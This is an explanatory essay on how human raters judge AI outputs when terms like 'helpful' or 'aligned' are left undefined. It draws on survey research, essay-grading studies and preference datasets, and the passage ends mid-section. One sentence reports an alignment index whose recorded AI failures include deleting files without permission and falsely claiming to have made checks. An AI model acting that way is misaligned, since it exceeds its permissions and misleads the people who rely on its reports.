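# How annotators rate AI outputs when the goal is left undefined

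## What it means to rate outputs on an undefined goal

Developers of AI language models rely on human judgements of model outputs to train new models and rank finished ones. Annotators often get only a general term, such as "better", "more helpful" or "more aligned", and have to work out for themselves what it covers. Researchers who study surveys, exam marking and machine learning have all looked at what people do in this situation.

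In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert compares two responses to the same February 2025 request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. One poem is in tidy rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes only occasionally, and its fish is optimistic because a three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Lambert asks which is better, without further instruction. Most readers could answer within seconds, but they would find it harder to say whether they had judged the rhymes, the joke about memory, or how optimistic the fish sounds.

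The person who answers is a rater, called an "annotator" in many papers. The task is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two outputs and picks one. The recorded pick is a preference label. A criterion is a stated property that an output must have to earn a higher rating. The goal of the goldfish task is undefined because it is described only by a general word, with no criteria for what counts towards it.

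### What happens to the labels

Lambert describes several ways of collecting judgements, including scoring one output alone, say from 1 to 5. The score is a holistic rating if the rater gives a single overall judgement, and a rubric score if it adds up points from a list of criteria. A rater can also compare two outputs on a graded scale. Some scales have a middle point for ties, but Anthropic's early eight-point scale had none, so raters had to choose. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on comparisons and reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". Comparisons suit requests that have no right answer, and people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

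Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It gives each answer to a request a score, r, and the predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so it learns to produce whatever influenced the raters.

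Public leaderboards use the same statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, but give one score to each chatbot instead of each answer. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Arena's *How It Works* page tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and to choose the one they prefer, but lists no criteria. Only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

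The top models' scores are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology outlet, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and another Gemini model second with 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Under the standard conversion, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and the leader would beat the 22nd-place model, which had 1488 points, only about 56% of the time. A feature that swings one vote in a hundred therefore has about as much effect as the gap between first and second place, though IT之家 treats a gap that size as within the margin of error. The outlet also notes that the table reflects users' subjective preference and does not test ability.

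A preference label records which output a rater chose, but not why. Two raters may pick the same goldfish poem, one for its rhymes and one for its last line, and leave identical records. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. They tried to recover reasons statistically from 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. With length and content held fixed, having more citations than the rival response lowered a response's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference. Drawing on a wider spread of sources raised the win rate by 1.8 points. Citation count is a cue here, a feature that is easy to notice and may affect the rating. The construct, the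 property that the rating should measure, was how good the answer was. Whether a cue is informative about the construct has to be established separately for each cue.

### Four ways for a word to be unclear

"Unclear" covers several different troubles, and they need different remedies.

Leaving a word undefined in the instructions need not matter. Annotators can judge which of two answers is longer without a definition of "longer". In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" amounts to saying that everyone can see what a horse is. They point out that people argue far less about an output's length than about its harmlessness.

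A vague word has borderline cases. The request for a "short" goldfish poem is an example. A poem of eight lines is short and one of eight hundred is not, but there is no exact line at which a poem stops being short. Setting a cut-off helps in a way that explaining the word at greater length does not, though any particular cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

An ambiguous word in the instructions can lead two raters to disagree even though each correctly answers the question as they read it. Suppose a news article contains an error and a chatbot's summary repeats it. The summary is accurate if "accurate" means faithful to the article, but inaccurate if it means true. One extra sentence in the instructions saying which meaning is intended would fix this.

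People who use a contested word know its rival meanings and defend their own. "Aligned" is the obvious example in this field. Kirk and colleagues found that some writers use it to mean that an AI system matches human standards, wants, intentions, goals or values, others to mean that it matches people's stated or idealised preferences, and some with far-future catastrophe in mind. Anyone who defines a contested word takes a side, and those on the other side have reason to object however clear the definition is.

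A single question can have all four problems. For example, researchers might ask raters only which of two replies is more harmful. "Harmful" then has no stated definition, no clear line separates mildly harmful replies from harmless ones, the harm could fall on the user or someone else, and people sincerely disagree about whether offensive speech counts.

### Good knives and good outputs

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" has no standard of its own and takes one from the noun it describes. "Red" doesn't depend on its noun in this way. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car". Someone who does not know what a hygrometer is for does not really know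 what "good hygrometer" means, but could find out by learning what hygrometers do.

Geach denied that this makes "good" ambiguous, and compared it with "the square of". There is no single number that you can multiply every number by to get its square, yet the phrase has one meaning, and the result is fixed once someone names a number. Likewise, a knife and a stomach need different properties to be good, and the noun determines which.

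Geach thought "thing" and "event" too empty to set a standard for what counts as good unless the context fills them in. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was simply a good event. "Output" is nearly as empty, since it covers a poem, a tax calculation and a refusal to help with a burglary. A rater who has to pick the better output needs a more specific noun, and the natural place to look is the request. Even then, "poem" helps less than "knife" would, because people broadly agree on what knives are for. One rater may look for the better poem and another for the better poem to read to a child, and neither is misusing the phrase "better poem".

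Under Arena's phrase "best fits your needs", voters judge responses by their own purpose. That works well enough for visitors who typed a request because they wanted the answer. Paid raters may have no use for what they are rating, such as a poem about a goldfish, and then have to imagine what someone who wanted it would need.

Geach's opponents, a group of Oxford philosophers, held that "good" mainly commends, so that "that is a good book" means something like "choose that book". If "better" only commends, a preference label records a choice, and there is little it could get wrong. If Geach is right, there is a standard once the noun is settled, and a rater can misjudge whether an output meets it. People who collect labels sometimes assume both. Kirk and colleagues point out that Ziegler and colleagues, in OpenAI's first paper on summarisation, call the evaluation of summaries subjective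 and, on the same page, treat disagreement between raters as noise.

### Who supplies the meaning

The term "empty signifier" in the title of Kirk and colleagues' paper comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word with no fixed referent that different groups fill with their own meanings. Its emptiness makes it politically useful, because people can rally round it without agreeing on what it means. Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" works much like this, since hardly anyone objects to it in principle but there is no shared definition to apply in practice.

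Building a dataset gives "alignment" a particular meaning, even if a mission statement leaves it abstract, because somebody has to write a question, hire raters and record their picks. If the developers don't supply that meaning, the raters will, so the values built in depend on who supplies it. Kirk and colleagues' most extreme examples are two projects that asked raters to judge alignment without defining it. One asked how far an edit had improved a response "in terms of alignment with human values", without saying what those values were.

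To make such choices visible, they sort datasets by two decisions. The first is whether raters judge a broad dimension, such as "good", or a specific one, such as honesty. The second is whether the developers write one definition for everyone to apply, which is prescriptive, or raters use their own, which is descriptive. Published projects cover all four combinations, including OpenAI's work on summaries, Google's LaMDA chatbot, voting on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

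| | Broad: a general goal | Specific: a named trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive:** the developers write the meaning down | OpenAI summaries: "which summary is best", plus a description of a good summary | LaMDA: informativeness, safety and quality, with guidelines for each |
| **Descriptive:** the raters bring the meaning | Chatbot Arena: which answer is "better", or a tie, or both bad | Anthropic red-teaming: which reply is more harmful, with no definition of "harmful" |

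Outsiders need to see the guidelines raters were given, as well as the question, to know whether a goal was defined. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the question "Which summary is best" looks as undefined as the goldfish task, but raters also had a description of a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original and serves the same purpose, together with notes on coherence and style. A later OpenAI project on summaries even preferred the present tense. Lambert reports that such guidelines normally never leave the laboratory. OpenAI did publish its full instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. It later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

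The right-hand column of the table shows that naming a trait does not define it. Anthropic's red-teaming researchers wrote that they deliberately left "harmful" undefined because the concept is complex and subjective. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset's documentation equates upvotes already cast on Reddit with "helpfulness", although users upvote posts for any reason they like. Even LaMDA's fairly detailed guidelines sometimes rely on the raters' common sense.

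Kirk and colleagues do not rank the four cells, and there are decent reasons to leave the question undefined. Developers who cannot list in advance everything that matters in an answer may learn more from a broad question, since raters can respond to qualities nobody thought to put on a form. However, the developers do not learn why raters preferred one answer. A descriptive approach also makes sense for studying how people differ, but less so for a developer who needs one consistent policy.

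### What Anthropic told its raters in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes one such dataset. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the "more helpful and honest" one. In a separate red-teaming task, they picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not set out to define helpfulness or harmlessness, and for the most part let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for not checking the data closely.

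At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by the quality of their conversations, because they guessed that people who write well also judge well. These details give a fairly concrete answer to Kirk and colleagues' question of whose meaning goes into a dataset.

The raters did have some guidance. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. A linked page of expanded instructions described an assistant that helps as a friend or an expert would, stays polite, and keeps to the point when the request is practical. In one of the page's worked examples, a user asked how to introduce a new dog to a cat. A reply that began by asking for a description of the pets counted as too indirect, and one that cited the experience of the assistant's own son counted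 as dishonest. Kirk and colleagues place this dataset among those with descriptive definitions, which fits Bai and colleagues' stated policy better than the expanded instructions.

Raters also did not always follow the written criteria. The expanded instructions asked them to check facts and to treat any web link with great suspicion, but Bai and colleagues report that they had not expected much fact-checking and that raters often preferred replies with broken links.

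When the researchers labelled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Bai and colleagues called this level of inter-rater agreement poor by the standard of similar projects, and suspected that the sample was unfavourable. The figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the two groups meant different things by "helpful", some raters were careless, or many pairs were too close to call. But the largest reward model, which had learned from the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Such a model smooths out individual quirks, so some of the disagreement was probably noise rather than a different idea of helpfulness.

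### Instructions since 2025

Recently published guidelines range from a single narrow criterion to none. The meaning of *alignment* has moved towards specified behaviour. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions of real use. The failures it reports include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have made checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

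*PADMÉ* (2026), a project on testing automatic judges of AI agents, gives its human raters very narrow instructions. They must "judge one criterion, and nothing else", and under the guidelines a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with how AI agents handle private information, gives raters guidelines and a practice example before they start. After small trials, its researchers simplified the instructions and reduced the workload, presumably because guidance only helps if people take it in.

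*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) asks raters to score the quality of each response from 1 to 5 based on its fluency, relevance and substance, in that order of importance. Many people would put relevance first, so the ranking is itself a contestable choice. The paper defines substance as being "meaningful, insightful, or interesting", terms that raters must also interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has more detailed guidelines, with separate guidance for different tasks, for objective and subjective questions, and for different levels of controversy. It still reports many pairs of responses with extremely ambiguous preferences, and it discards a pair when the rater cannot decide.

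Some recent studies still ask raters to choose between responses without defining what makes one better. Raters for *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, saw a request and two responses and chose between a win for A, a win for B and a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers stressed overall preference in the instructions and avoided presenting more personalisation as a good thing. They had a sound reason to leave the goal open, because they wanted to know whether people like personalised answers, and a criterion that favoured personalisation would have decided the result in advance.

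## How people answer a question whose key word has no definition

Survey researchers have for decades asked the public questions containing words such as "happy" or "household furniture", and psychologists have studied how people arrive at their answers. A rater scoring a chatbot's reply for "alignment" faces a similar task, so this research gives some idea of what raters do when nobody has defined the word.

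### Four steps to an answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgement, and fit the judgement to the available answers. An undefined key word can cause problems at each of these steps.

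Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a letter asking an airline to refund a missed flight and falsely claiming that the user was ill. The chatbot writes a good letter but leaves out the illness and explains why. A rater then has to score the reply's alignment from 1 to 7 without a definition of alignment.

The rater first has to work out what the question is about. The reply falls short if alignment means doing what the user wants, but does well if it means honesty. Alignment might also mean following the developer's policy on false claims, which the rater may never have seen. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski, people may recall the relevant attitude automatically when they know an issue well, but have to search for it when the issue is new, and earlier questions can influence that search.

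The rater then recalls some of the things that bear on the score. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this step as a kind of sampling that favours whatever comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most to the person. In one of their surveys, some people answered four questions about women's rights, scattered among unrelated ones, before a question about abortion. They supported legal abortion more than people who had first answered questions about traditional values. Abortion is a familiar issue, so the earlier questions probably affected what people thought of rather than how they understood the question.

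A definition of alignment partly serves to remind raters what to consider at this step. A rater whose instructions mention honesty will look for false claims, but a rater without such instructions may think of honesty only if the previous reply contained a blatant lie. People who know and care little about an issue may recall almost nothing and rely on superficial features of the situation instead.

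A rater who has thought of both honesty and the user's wishes still has to decide how much each one counts. Earlier questions can affect that decision too. In a survey experiment that Tourangeau and Rasinski describe, roughly half of respondents agreed that the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. Nearly three quarters agreed if they had just been asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made fairness seem relevant. The rater also needs a standard of comparison, which could be an ideal reply, a typical one or the last one on the screen. The refund letter may seem very well aligned to a rater who has just read several bad replies.

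Finally, the rater has to turn a judgement such as "honest, but not what the user asked for" into a number. The numbers on the scale can affect the rating a good deal, as Schwarz (1993) explains in *Judgement in a Social Context*. He and his colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the bottom six. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of notable success when it stood next to a 0, but outright failure when it stood next to a −5. By the same logic, a scale from −3 to +3 could produce higher alignment scores than one from 1 to 7, because raters would take the bottom of the scale to mean a harmful reply rather than an unimpressive one.

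A pairwise comparison mostly removes this last problem, because the rater only has to choose one of the two outputs. The rater still has to interpret the question, recall what is relevant and weigh it.

### Babysitters, lamps and official definitions

Many survey organisations require interviewers to read each question exactly as written. Under the strictest rules, an interviewer who is asked "What do you mean by household furniture?" may only repeat the question or the possible answers, or reply "whatever it means to you". These rules are meant to stop interviewers from influencing answers and to give everyone the same question, but people may still understand the same words differently. Such misinterpretation is easiest to measure with questions that have a right answer.

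In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) tested how well such rules work. Fifty-five interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents in a laboratory and asked them 12 questions from ongoing government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The respondents answered about fictional people, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers never saw. The government had official definitions of the key words, so every question had a correct answer.

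Each respondent had six plain scenarios and six complicated ones. One question asked whether Pat had more than one job. In the plain version, Pat babysat for one family all week. In the complicated version, Pat babysat for different families on different days. The official definition still counts babysitting for several employers as one job. The definition of household furniture excludes lamps, so someone who has bought only a lamp has not bought household furniture.

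The interviewers worked under five sets of rules. One group never explained anything, and their interviews took a median of 3.4 minutes. The other four groups differed in when they could explain a word, and in whether they had to read out the official definition or could paraphrase it. Their interviews took longer:

| When the interviewer explained a word | Reading out the definition | In the interviewer's own words |
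|---|---|---|
| Only when the respondent asked | 7.8 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Also whenever the respondent seemed to need it | 7.6 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

In plain cases, nearly all the answers were correct under all five sets of rules. In complicated cases, respondents got about 27% right without explanation, and 87% right when interviewers could explain whatever seemed necessary in their own words. Across the five groups, each extra minute of interview was associated with a gain of about 7 percentage points in accuracy.

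When interviewers gave parts of a definition that were accurate but irrelevant to the case, respondents got 15 of 46 complicated questions right (33%), hardly better than with no explanation. A long guideline for raters could fail in the same way if it leaves out the kind of case they are rating.

Respondents whose interviewers would not explain anything asked for an explanation on only 1.6% of questions (about four of some 260), compared with 32.9% in the other four groups. Most respondents in the first group therefore never asked, and never found out that the interviewer would have refused. It isn't obvious why the groups differed so much, since interviewers in two of the other groups were also supposed to wait until someone asked. Even respondents who could get help asked for it on only 47% of complicated questions. A developer who gets no questions from raters therefore has little reason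 to think that the instructions were clear.

Easy questions can also hide the problem. People who answer all the easy questions correctly but only 27% of the complicated ones will still get about 93% right overall if one question in ten is complicated, but only about 64% if half are. A trial run on obvious questions would therefore reveal little wrong with the wording.

The researchers had designed the complicated scenarios to be awkward, so the laboratory result might have exaggerated the trouble in real surveys. For *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000), Conrad and Schober therefore interviewed 227 people from a national sample about their own homes and purchases. Everyone had a strict interview first. About a week later, 118 had another strict interview, and 109 had one in which the interviewer could freely explain the questions. Those 109 changed their answers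 more often, and the reasons they gave fitted the official definitions better. Conrad and Schober concluded that people misread some questions often enough to compromise the data, and that testing and rewording the questions would not easily fix this.

Raters usually work at a screen with no interviewer. This may make it easier to get them to look up definitions, since clicking takes little effort and doesn't require admitting ignorance to a stranger. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, describe a computer version of the experiment in which respondents could click on highlighted words to see definitions. They often did so when the researchers had told them that the definitions were essential for accurate answers.

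### Random answers or reasonable guesses

People who don't know what a question means often answer it anyway, and researchers disagree about what such answers are worth.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are random. He used data from three rounds of interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If everyone either held a fixed view or flipped a fair coin, only about three in ten held a view. Those three would give the same answer twice, and half of the other seven would do so by chance.

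Converse also noticed that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have been the better guide. He concluded that some people had firm views while others had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Such random answers are now known as non-attitudes. This model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds about those.

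Invented issues seem to offer the purest examples of non-attitudes, since nobody can have formed an opinion about them beforehand. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. One third offered a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item named after the magazine that had just retold the story. Bishop had made the Act up. Schwarz puts the usual share of people who answer such questions at about 30% to 50%, but it varies with the way researchers ask. American studies found that it fell from about a third to about a tenth when interviewers first offered people the chance to say that they had no opinion, as Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, report. When the pollster YouGov tried Bishop's question in Britain, 9% of people wanted to repeal the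 Act and 9% wanted to keep it, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

People answering at random would produce an even split like YouGov's. But so would half of these people guessing that the Act did something good and the other half guessing that it did something bad. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change the information people have and see whether their answers change.

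Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991), in *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research*, asked German students what they thought of an invented "educational contribution". Some had just estimated the average tuition fees at American universities, at a time when German universities charged none. Others had just estimated how much money the Swedish government gives each student. The students asked about Sweden liked the contribution better. When the researchers asked what it was, the students' definitions showed that they had used the previous question to work out its meaning.

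Tourangeau and Rasinski found a similar effect when they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a real but obscure proposal before the US Congress. When the question immediately followed several about inflation, 27.5% of people favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. They had apparently taken it for a measure against inflation. The effect disappeared when the inflation questions were spread through the questionnaire, where people were less likely to connect them with the bill. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, it also disappeared when the question explained the issue. This is fairly direct evidence that people rely on context because the question lacks a definition.

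Schwarz explains such results using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People normally assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant, truthful, informative and clear, and use this assumption to work out what the speaker means. Somebody who asks about an educational contribution presumably has one in mind, and the previous question is the best clue to what it is. Schwarz thinks the respondents are behaving sensibly and the researchers are breaking the rules of conversation.

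If he is right, people should pay less attention to information that nobody seems to have chosen for them. Schwarz and his colleagues tested this by repeating part of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People read a description of a man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated how likely he was to be an engineer. They knew he came from a group in which only 30% were engineers. They put the probability at 76% when they believed a psychologist had written the description, but at only 40% when they believed a computer had assembled it from randomly drawn sentences.

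The evidence on invented issues favors Schwarz's view over the coin-flip account. If people had answered at random, a question about Swedish grants would not have made them like the educational contribution more. Sturgis and Smith also reject the coin-flip account. In their British survey, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on non-existent policies, especially if they had stated their interest just beforehand, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to do so. Cues in the question also affect answers about real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments in which small changes in wording produced large changes in reported opinion on the USA Patriot Act, which the public knew little about.

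Converse's evidence is harder to explain away, because it came from real issues and from people who changed their answers when the question stayed the same. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer an account that can accommodate both sides. They argue that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when someone forms it while answering, out of whatever is salient, instead of recalling one they already had. Someone who answers this way can have a reason for every answer and still answer differently next time, as raters of AI outputs sometimes do.

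### What raters have to go on

The two explanations lead to different predictions about preference labels. Suppose that 40% of raters have a real view about which of two replies is more aligned, and that 80% of those prefer reply A. If everyone else picks at random, A's win rate will be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62%. A reward model trained on these labels would put A ahead by about 0.5 points, compared with about 1.4 if it were trained only on labels from raters with a view. The random choices make the preference look weaker, but A still wins, and with enough labels the developer can be confident of that. Raters without a view could also be biased, for example towards the reply on the left, but developers can cancel out that bias by swapping the sides at random.

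Raters who infer an undefined word's meaning from context may all make the same wrong guess, because they see much the same screen. If they do, collecting more labels makes the developer more confident of an answer to the wrong question. Inter-rater agreement could also be high, which would look like a sign of good data.

The items a rater has already judged are the closest equivalent to the question about Swedish grants. A rater who has just judged ten replies to dangerous requests may take "alignment" to mean safety and give the refund letter a 6. After ten replies that ignored the user's instructions, the same rater might take it to mean obedience and give the letter a 3. Worked examples in the instructions probably have a similar but longer-lasting effect. In Anthropic's dog-and-cat example, asking about the pets counted against a reply, so a rater could reasonably conclude that clarifying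 questions are bad in general.

The form can also suggest what the developer wants. If it has a box for reporting factual errors, raters may infer that accuracy is part of alignment. If it has no button for a tie or "can't tell", the developer should expect more made-up preferences, as in a survey that doesn't let people say they have no opinion. Raters may even draw conclusions from the choice of replies. If two replies are identical except that one has headings, a rater may assume the headings matter, because otherwise there would be no point in comparing them.

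Asking about specific qualities before overall quality may also change what raters take "overall quality" to mean. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a survey in which fewer people called themselves very happy overall if they had just answered a question about their marriage. One explanation is that they had already covered their marriage and took the general question to be about the rest of their lives. A rater who has just scored accuracy and politeness might likewise take "overall quality" to mean everything else. However, the happiness result does not always replicate, and people may treat the general question as a summary when it follows a longer list of specific ones.

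Raters can also infer what is wanted from how they are paid. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, people could earn a bonus for matching the estimates of a panel of experts. Schwarz points out that people probably assumed these experts were psychologists, and so had good reason to base their answers on the personality description. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would encourage people to predict the majority's choice instead of judging the replies for themselves.

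Paying raters a fixed amount per item rewards speed, which encourages them to satisfice, or give the first acceptable answer to save effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick introduced the idea to survey research in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a good answer would take a lot of thought, some people search their memories or weigh the evidence only partially, and others skip both steps. A satisficing rater might pick the refund letter because it is polite, which answers an easier question than the one on the form. Such errors may not be random, so collecting more labels would not necessarily average them out.

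Telling raters to think harder might not remove the influence of earlier questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that if those questions have already biased what comes to mind, further thought may only bring up more thoughts with the same bias. They expect the effect to fade only once people have gone through most of what they believe about the subject, which few raters have time to do.

Developers could test for these effects by showing different raters the same pair of replies after different items, or by telling half of the raters that a computer had picked the pair at random. If the labels differ between the groups, the raters were relying on context.

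### When there is no official answer

The comparison with surveys is limited because the clarification experiments treated an answer as correct if it matched the government's definition. A respondent who counted a lamp as furniture had not misused the word, and the government could have chosen to include lamps. Schober and colleagues could report that 27% or 87% of answers were correct only because the government had already decided such cases.

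They are cautious about extending their results to questions of opinion, where the "true value" may not exist until someone asks. Explaining what "happiness" means could bias the answers, but if people understand the word in very different ways, the survey may not measure what it is meant to.

Some developers know what they mean by "aligned" but have not told their raters. Those raters are in the same position as the respondents who had to decide whether Pat had one job or several, so the 27% figure is a reasonable warning about their ratings. Other developers have not decided whether a chatbot should leave out the invented illness. If they decided and then explained the word to raters, the scores would become more uniform, but only because of that decision, and nobody could independently check whether the new scores were more accurate.

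Deliberately leaving the word undefined shows what people count as a good reply only if the raters supply the interpretation themselves. The German students had no view of the educational contribution until they formed one from the previous question, and a rater who infers the meaning of "aligned" from the last ten items reveals little about their own values.

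## Disagreement between raters and changes of mind within one rater

If raters have to decide for themselves what "aligned" means, two raters may choose different meanings, and one rater may change their mind from one day to the next. The resulting labels conflict, but labels can also conflict because a rater was careless or because two outputs were about equally good. The developer has to do some work to tell these causes apart.

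### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

The closest early test of an undefined goal used student essays. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers to sort 300 essays by college freshmen into nine piles by "general merit". The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They had no criteria and followed their own hunches. The study, from the Educational Testing Service in the US, aimed to find out why people disagree about student writing, as a step towards closer agreement in college admissions.

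Of the 300 essays, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and every essay received at least five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, where 1 would mean that the grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. With 53 readers, one or two with unusual judgments are enough to put an essay in an extra pile, and readers whose ratings correlate at .31 would spread a typical essay over seven or more piles anyway. The correlation is the better measure of agreement because it doesn't depend on the number of readers.

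The readers' professions explained little about their grades. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so there was no sign that lawyers or scientists had a standard of their own. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, the researchers found substantial agreement about general merit, plus five "schools of thought" that cut across the professions.

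They found the five schools by factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between all 1,378 pairs of readers. Readers who value the same things tend to put the same essays in the top piles, so they correlate more with each other than with everyone else. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden scales that would account for these patterns, and gives each reader a "loading" on each scale. Multiplying two readers' loadings on each scale and adding the products should roughly give their actual correlation. For example, two readers with loadings of .6 and .5 on one scale, and zero on the others, should correlate at about .30.

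The analysis shows which readers belong together but not what they have in common, so the researchers used comments that the readers had written on the essays. They named each school after what its members tended to comment on: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording.

This step has drawn much criticism. Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, counts himself among several writing scholars who have called the study reductive. Another, Bob Broad, charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. On the technical side, many different sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, and the analyst usually picks the set that is easiest to interpret. Comments may also be a poor guide to what drove a grade. A reader who cares mainly about ideas may still circle the spelling mistakes because they are easier to point to.

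Haswell now thinks Diederich has had "something of a bum rap". Diederich later built a marking scale with eight criteria, but he meant it as a common vocabulary to help teachers settle their differences. He had also drafted a 97-item student profile, so he probably didn't believe that five words covered everything worth noticing.

### How a crowd produces a reliable average

A correlation of .31 is too low to let one reader decide who gets into college, but averaging several readers' grades helps. The Spearman–Brown formula, named after two psychologists, predicts how reliable the average of k readers will be. Reliability here means how well their average would correlate with the average of k new readers from the same pool:

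reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual readers' ratings. When r is .31, reliability is .47 with two readers, .64 with four, .80 (a conventional target) with nine, and .96 with all 53.

British examiners averaged raters' marks long before people rated AI outputs. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) reports that in 1940 the county of Devon had four teachers quickly mark each of about 2,500 essays by children applying to secondary schools, and averaged the marks. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the scheme, argued that the markers were consistent with "some supra-individual standard", so their consistency was arguably evidence that the marks were valid as well as reliable. The psychologist Cyril Burt had been more cautious in 1936, finding that pooled impressions were more reliable than one marker's but recognising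 that markers might value different parts of an essay very differently.

Burt's caution was justified, because averaging only removes errors that vary at random from reader to reader. Suppose that 70% of readers grade only on ideas and 30% only on mechanics, and that essays with good ideas are no more likely than others to have good mechanics. If random slips make up a little under half of the variation in each reader's grades, two readers' grades will correlate at .31 on average, and the average of nine readers' grades will again have a reliability of about .80, even though the readers have no common standard. In a large crowd, the average grade would correlate at .92 with the quality of the ideas and at .39 with the mechanics, so it would mostly reflect the larger group's standard. If the proportions were reversed, it would mostly reflect mechanics and be just as reliable.

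Diederich's readers shared a core standard, so their average would reflect both that standard and the most common school of thought. Nobody could tell from the average alone how much each contributed.

Majority voting favours the larger group even more. In the same example, when one essay has clearly better ideas and the other clearly better mechanics, a large crowd will almost always pick the one with better ideas, so the 30% who prioritise mechanics will rarely affect the result.

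People also disagree when they rate chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers, with no guidelines on what made an answer good. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings also varied between random samples of 100 participants. But even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared alongside three others.

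### What an agreement rate leaves open

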